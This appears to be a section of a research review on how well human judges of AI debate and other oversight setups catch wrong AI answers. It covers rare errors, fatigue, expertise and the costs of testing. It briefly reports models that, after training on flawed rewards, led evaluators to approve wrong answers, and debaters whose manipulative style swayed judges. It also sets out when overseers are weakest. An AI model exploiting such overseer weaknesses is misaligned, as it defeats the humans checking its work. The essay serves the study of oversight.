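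Professionals with lives at stake, and not only hurried volunteers, can miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, and they missed 12%.

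Expertise and serious consequences evidently did not remove the effect. The two settings differed in other ways, since the radiologists who read the balanced set knew they were in a study. But debate experiments differ from real oversight in the same way.

Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 answers, of which 10 are wrong. If judges in a balanced experiment missed 12% of wrong answers, we would expect the overseer to miss about one. If the overseer's true miss rate is 30%, three will get through. The experiment would then have underestimated the number of missed errors by a factor of 2.5, even if the same people later did the job.

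When targets are rare, people mostly demand more evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Some misses come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, largely removed the effect of rarity on misses by letting people take back their last response. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted with images that looked more like real luggage.

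Reading arguments may not work exactly like searching an image, because a debater who points at the fault makes it easier to find. But if one AI system answers and another objects, and the answer is nearly always right, the overseer learns that objections are nearly always wrong, and the rare valid one looks like the rest.

### Tired professionals and their shortcuts

The most famous evidence that professionals tire comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break.

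The fall is too steep for tiredness alone to explain. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out in a reply that prisoners without lawyers, who rarely win parole, tended to come last before a break. *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed by simulation that part of the pattern would appear if favourable rulings take longer and judges avoid starting a long case just before they stop. Fatigue may still contribute, but this study can't show by how much.

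Laboratory evidence on sustained attention is older and clearer. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. Carro and colleagues' participants each judged only one short debate, so their results don't show how a full working day affects judges.

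*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a mathematical model of why this matters. In it, a person checks an AI's claim in several steps, accepting it after enough passes and rejecting it at the first failure. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but gives a true claim another chance to fail and leaves less effort for each step.

Suppose a claim must pass five checks to be accepted. If the overseer carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim passes all five about 77% of the time, since 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. If tiredness lowers the overseer's accuracy to 90%, that falls to about 59%. Fatigue can therefore undermine a thorough review by making the overseer reject good work, and a sensible manager may respond by ordering fewer checks. The paper has no human participants, so it provides no evidence of how quickly real reviewers' accuracy declines.

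Reviewers of scientific papers offer a closer comparison than parole judges. They are experts who read arguments, usually unpaid, out of duty or interest. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, sent papers with nine major planted errors to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers reported an average of 2.6 errors on the first paper, and short training made little difference. Some may have noticed more errors than they reported, because they stopped listing them once they had found enough to reject the paper. Even so, the reviewers' checks were far from complete despite their commitment to their profession.

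Experts also share some of the habits that worry people who run crowd studies. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimates that language models wrote or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. These figures don't measure cheating, since a reviewer can use a chatbot to polish honest opinions. But the deadline pattern suggests that a lack of time tempts conscientious people as well as those who want a quick fee.

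### What expertise adds

Subject knowledge makes a large difference on questions that require it. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) tested people on 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant subject got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than 30 minutes on a typical question and could search the web. Guessing would have got 25%. No realistic accuracy bonus would have closed the gap between the two groups, because the people from other fields were already trying.

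The *GPQA* result shows how much knowledge debaters would have to supply to a judge from outside the field, but not whether they can.

Experts can also miss things they aren't looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths called nodules. The radiologists found 55% of the nodules and untrained observers found 12%. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists and all of the untrained observers missed it.

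An expert overseer may find most of the errors that the job description mentions but miss a kind that nobody expected. Hiring experts improves detection of known kinds of error much more reliably than detection of new ones.

### The case that crowd judges understate good oversight

Real overseers might do better than paid judges. They may know the subject, and they can spend an afternoon on one answer, run the code, consult a colleague and pass on a case they can't settle. They may also care about the result in a way that a 50-cent bonus can't reproduce.

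There is good evidence that knowledge and time improve accuracy. The *GPQA* experts were nearly twice as accurate as the non-experts, and readers of QuALITY's stories did far better with unlimited time than with 45 seconds. A hurried novice's low score therefore does not prove that people can't judge debates well.

Setting aside judgments made with low confidence also looks promising. When Carro and colleagues counted only judgments with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0% and kept 27.6% of the judgments. Someone would still have to decide the remaining cases, which are probably harder.

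Most of the improvement in panels' accuracy came from reading the debate. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three. Their majority verdicts were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 45.8% and 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. But individuals in a largely overlapping sample were already right about 61% of the time after reading the debate. Letting people discuss the debate before a final verdict did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

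The claim that judges would decide better if they cared more has the weakest support. Barnes and colleagues' smart, motivated judges still could not make the method reliable. Medical reviewers missed most of the planted errors, and students in Nairobi with a month's income at stake made about as many mistakes as before on most tasks. Commitment probably prevents skimming, which helps where skimming is common, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge or evidence.

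### The case that they overstate it

The opposite argument is that judges perform better in experiments than they would as real overseers. The task is short and new, judges are monitored through the software, and attention checks are used to remove the worst performers. Crowd judges also expect deception because they read in the instructions that one side is wrong. An annotator in the third month of a contract has none of these reasons to stay alert.

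The effect of novelty is the least certain part of this argument. Boredom lowers vigilance, but practice improves skill, and the two may cancel out. Khan and colleagues' judges were still accurate after many weeks, but they were well paid and had to explain every verdict, so the same may not hold for cheaper annotation work. A team with several weeks of judgments could compare each person's early and late verdicts on equally hard debates at no extra cost.

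Many annotators, like judges in experiments, are observed: they work under audits, and their employers can record how long they spend on each item. Research on accountability shows that whether observation helps depends on what people think the observer wants. A crowd judge may read carefully to please a researcher, while an annotator may work fast to please a manager.

The rarity of faults is a much stronger reason to expect worse results in practice. It raised miss rates among radiologists doing their ordinary jobs, and an employer can't remove it by hiring better people. Planting errors can make faults less rare, but it adds work.

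Training against the overseer is the other serious concern. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, well-paid evaluators approved far more wrong answers after the model had learned from a flawed reward. Ordinary crowd judges also shifted towards debaters with a manipulative style, even though nobody had optimised that style against them. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in strength between overseer and AI, but every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger. Human experiments with prompted models include neither training against the overseer nor this growing gap, so they are likely to overstate how well debate judges perform.

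These arguments are about accuracy, and not all of them apply to the comparison between debate and consultancy. Rare faults and tired overseers could lower accuracy by the same amount in both formats and leave debate's lead unchanged. Training could widen the lead if the second debater exposes tricks the first has learned, or eliminate it if both learn tricks.

A payment scheme used for one group of judges can't simply be applied to another. A $15 bonus can change what a crowd judge does in the next ten minutes. A salaried reviewer usually can't earn such a bonus, so the employer's money would instead affect the review by paying for a lighter caseload, a second reviewer or a specialist. Evidence on crowd bonuses applies most directly to annotators who earn a fee per item.

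A direct test would give the same debates to crowd judges, annotators and experts, and randomly vary how often the AI's answer is wrong. Each group would need to judge about 77 wrong answers to distinguish a miss rate of 12% from one of 30% with 80% power, and more after allowing for the similarity between one person's judgments. Reaching 77 takes 154 judgments if half the answers are wrong, but 7,700 if 1% are, or nearly 1,300 hours at ten minutes each. At $18 an hour, the cost per group rises from about $460 to about $23,000, and experts would cost several times more.
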